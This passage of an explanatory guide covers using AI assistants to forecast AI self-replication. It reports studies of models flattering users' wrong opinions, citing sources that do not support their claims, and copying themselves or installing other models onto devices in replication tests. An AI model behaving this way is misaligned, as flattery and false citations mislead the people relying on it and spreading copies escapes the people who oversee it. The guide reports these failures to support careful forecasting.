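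Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned with it, compared with nine people (21%) in the main study, so the difference could easily be chance. Users disliked this model, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10.

Some AI systems now roughly match superforecasters without human help, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study in which AI did better than people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. On questions like these, someone with no special knowledge may make an AI's forecast worse by changing it. AI systems have no comparable record of forecasting self-replication, so people have more reason to examine the AI's reasoning on that question.

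AI advice can also affect groups differently from individuals. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups that mixed people and models outperformed groups of only people or only models. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites evidence that AI advice can make individuals more accurate and the crowd less so. If everyone takes the same advice, their errors no longer cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it.

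### Faults that affect a forecast

#### Wrong or unsupported citations

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of research assistants. In the first, which checked whether cited pages supported the claims, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the second, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

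*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research, found that readers could not verify 10% to 20% of some assistants' claims from the citations. One AI report said a British investigation of Amazon closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another made a true claim about a company takeover but cited a page that apparently never existed.

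Even at the lower rate of 10%, about 88% of reports with 20 claims will contain at least one that can't be verified, assuming the claims are independent.

#### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with the person using them, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when users stated a wrong opinion without any argument, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. The average rate barely changed when users described themselves as beginners or experts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work showing that models move their estimates further towards a user's belief than the evidence justifies.

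*BASIL* (2025) compares a model's probabilities when it sees no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's own opinion. A forecaster can test her assistant the same way. Suppose it gives 20% when it sees no opinion, 30% when told that another forecaster believes 60%, and 45% when told that she believes 60%. The log-odds rise by 0.54 from the first answer to the second, and by another 0.65 from the second to the third. The first rise could be a reasonable response to someone else's judgment, but the second is harder to defend because only the source of the opinion has changed.

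#### Old information

A model's own knowledge stops when its training data ends, and searching the web only partly solves this. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that fabricated and outdated web pages turned up in one live forecasting test, and that few forecasting agents account for the age of their evidence. Outdated evidence is an especially serious problem when forecasting self-replication, because the success rate in Palisade's tests rose from 16% to 81% between two Claude models released three months apart.

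#### Errors that models share

Asking several models helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. All three models also leaned towards Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

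The formula used earlier for related questions, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), also gives the number of independent answers equivalent to *n* correlated ones. The table applies it to Spiro's figure and to two other studies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested models that judge text, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates.

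| Answers | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 30 numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 10 forecasts, at Spiro's correlation | 0.77 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, even a thousand answers would be worth only 1.3 independent ones. That figure is probably too low, because Spiro's measure includes errors that nobody could have avoided. If two forecasters correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake. The models studied are also old.

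Voting among models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

It is unclear how much it helps to choose models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. But newer models do err in different directions. In *rTaste* (2026), where agents designed experiments and forecast the results, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and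 Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low.

### Working through one question

The procedure below applies these findings to the question "Will an AI system replicate onto 50 or more devices before 2030?" Some steps have experimental support, and others are only sensible practice.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Fix the wording | Sensible practice |
| Write down one's own estimate | Mixed experimental results |
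| Collect dated sources and open them | Tests show that citations are often wrong, but not how much checking them improves a forecast |
| Ask for the best case for Yes and for No | Sensible practice |
| Ask different models in fresh sessions | Small gains in experiments |
| Run coherence tests | Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but removing contradictions does not reliably help |
| Pool the estimates | Averaging usually beats choosing between opinions, if they concern the same question |
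| Record the forecast and set review dates | Sensible practice |

#### Fix the wording

The forecaster should give the assistant the full resolution criteria, because the title leaves out most of the conditions. She can also ask it to list borderline cases, then decide herself which ones count before anyone estimates a probability. One such case is a large model that installs a smaller model on each device, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's test. Suppose she gives the event a 25% chance if such cases count, and thinks four in ten qualifying outbreaks would be of this kind. If they don't count, her forecast drops to 15%.

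#### Write down one's own estimate

Suppose her own estimate is the 25% from the four-step decomposition. She should write it down with a one-sentence explanation and not show it to the assistant, which might otherwise agree with it.

Experiments do not show that making a forecast before consulting AI is enough to protect the forecaster. The executives in the Nvidia experiment made their own forecasts before they consulted ChatGPT, and those forecasts still got worse. In Ming's study, the people who used AI to check an earlier guess did worst of all. However, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a 2021 study reporting that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance on AI.

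A forecaster who writes down her estimate before consulting the assistant can see how far it has moved her. If she goes from 25% to 45%, she should be able to name the fact that changed her mind, and she should go back to 25% if she can point only to how confident the assistant sounded.

#### Collect dated sources and open them

She should ask for primary sources, such as the paper that reports a test. For each claim, she should also ask when the event happened, when the page was published, who made the measurement, and which exact sentence supports the claim. Then she should open the pages to check these details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) was written with AI help, but people did the fact-checking and quality control because of AI's weaknesses in accuracy and source verification.

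A genuine citation can still mislead. An assistant might report that Claude Opus 4.6 copied itself in 81% of Palisade's runs, when Opus had installed a Qwen model instead. It might also cite the 2026 review by Allen and colleagues for a judgment that rests on 2025 tests, and a reader couldn't tell from the review's date that the evidence was older.

More searching does not always produce a better forecast. In *rTaste*, agents that did their own reading and searching did not forecast measurably better than a model given only the agents' starting paper and the written plans for their experiments. But when forecasting self-replication, a model without access to recent sources could miss the most important tests.

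#### Ask for the best case for Yes and for No

She should ask for each case in a separate session, so that the assistant doesn't settle on a compromise or defend its first answer. The case for Yes might be that agents can already set up copies, that hobbyists released large worms when it was easy, and that one success in three years is enough. The case for No might be that few exposed devices can run a capable model, that owners and hosts would remove the copies, and that the rules exclude any outbreak that needs an operator's signals to continue.

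The useful part of the two cases is where they differ on a fact. Both could start from the premise that a capable system will exist, but they rest on opposite assumptions about how long copies would survive, so she should spend her remaining time on evidence about removal rates. A language model can write an eloquent case for either side of almost any question, so an eloquent case is not evidence in itself.

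#### Ask different models in fresh sessions

She then gives the same rules and checked sources to models from three companies, but withholds her own estimate and the Manifold price. Suppose they answer 30%, 40% and 55%. The rest of this example uses the median, 40%, as the AI estimate.

Two experiments suggest that using several models helps a little. In *rTaste*, the average of six models had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.192 for the agent that designed the experiment. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. When the models came from different companies and had the same information, their error fell by about 4% on a logarithmic score. Three copies of one model did not improve. The 4% improvement is weak evidence because the researchers tested four arrangements without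 correcting for the number of tests.

Rewording the question or asking one model many times is probably not worth the effort. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that the wordings it tested made little difference to accuracy, and Xu and colleagues say that repeated sampling produces similar numbers.

#### Run coherence tests

She can ask each model for the probability of replication onto ten devices, and of replication onto 50 by an earlier deadline, to see whether the answers contradict each other. She should also ask for the probability of each step. Suppose the model that gave 40% also gives 0.9 for capability, 0.7 for an attempt, 0.6 for survival and 0.8 for a timely report. Their product is 30%. She can ask the model to explain the difference, but should not automatically accept whichever number it changes. The 40% may include a route that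 the steps leave out, or it may have been a guess.

#### Pool the estimates

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that simple averages of several opinions are usually more accurate than people's attempts to choose among them. A common way to average probabilities is to convert them to log-odds, take the mean and convert the result back to a probability. The forecaster now has three numbers to pool, including the 82% price from Manifold in April 2025.

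| Estimate | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Manifold price | 82% | 4.56 | 1.52 |
| Her decomposition | 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| AI models | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the 50% is not yet trustworthy. Averaging works when people forecast the same event and differ because of random errors or different information. The odds implied by the Manifold price are nearly 14 times those from the decomposition. A gap that large suggests that one estimate is badly wrong or that the two concern different events, and the right response depends on which is true.

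| Possible cause of the gap | Response | New result |
|---|---|---|
| The market price is old and few people traded | Leave it out | 32% |
| Traders expected the market to count outbreaks that a person directs | Leave it out, because it forecasts a different event | 32% |
| The decomposition underestimates how long copies survive | Raise the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8 and pool all three again | 56% |
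| The AI models had found the market price and moved towards it | Ask again without it, and pool all three | 46%, if their estimate falls to 30% |

The first explanation has the most evidence, since the market had few traders and did not react to the Fudan result. She therefore has good reason to leave out the market price, which gives 32%. This figure is rough because she and the AI models relied on the same laboratory tests and could both be wrong about survival.

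If a market on this question were actively traded, its price would be worth including in the average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. If the average includes the price, the AI should make its estimate without seeing it, because otherwise the price would affect the average twice.

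#### Record the forecast and set review dates

She might round the result to 30% and record it with the date, the rules, the sources, the names of the models and her reasons. She should also list what would change her mind, such as a small model spreading across password-protected devices or a study of how quickly hosts remove unwanted agents. She should review the forecast every six months and whenever one of these happens.

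The probability should fall even if there is no news, because less time remains. If the 30% covers 2027 to 2029 and the risk is constant, it should be about 21% at the start of 2028 and 11% at the start of 2029. If she still says 30% at the start of 2029, she is implying that the yearly risk has roughly tripled, and her record should explain why.

At each review, the forecaster should first give the old sources to the current models, then add the new sources. If the estimate changes before she adds the new sources, the change comes from the models rather than from new evidence.
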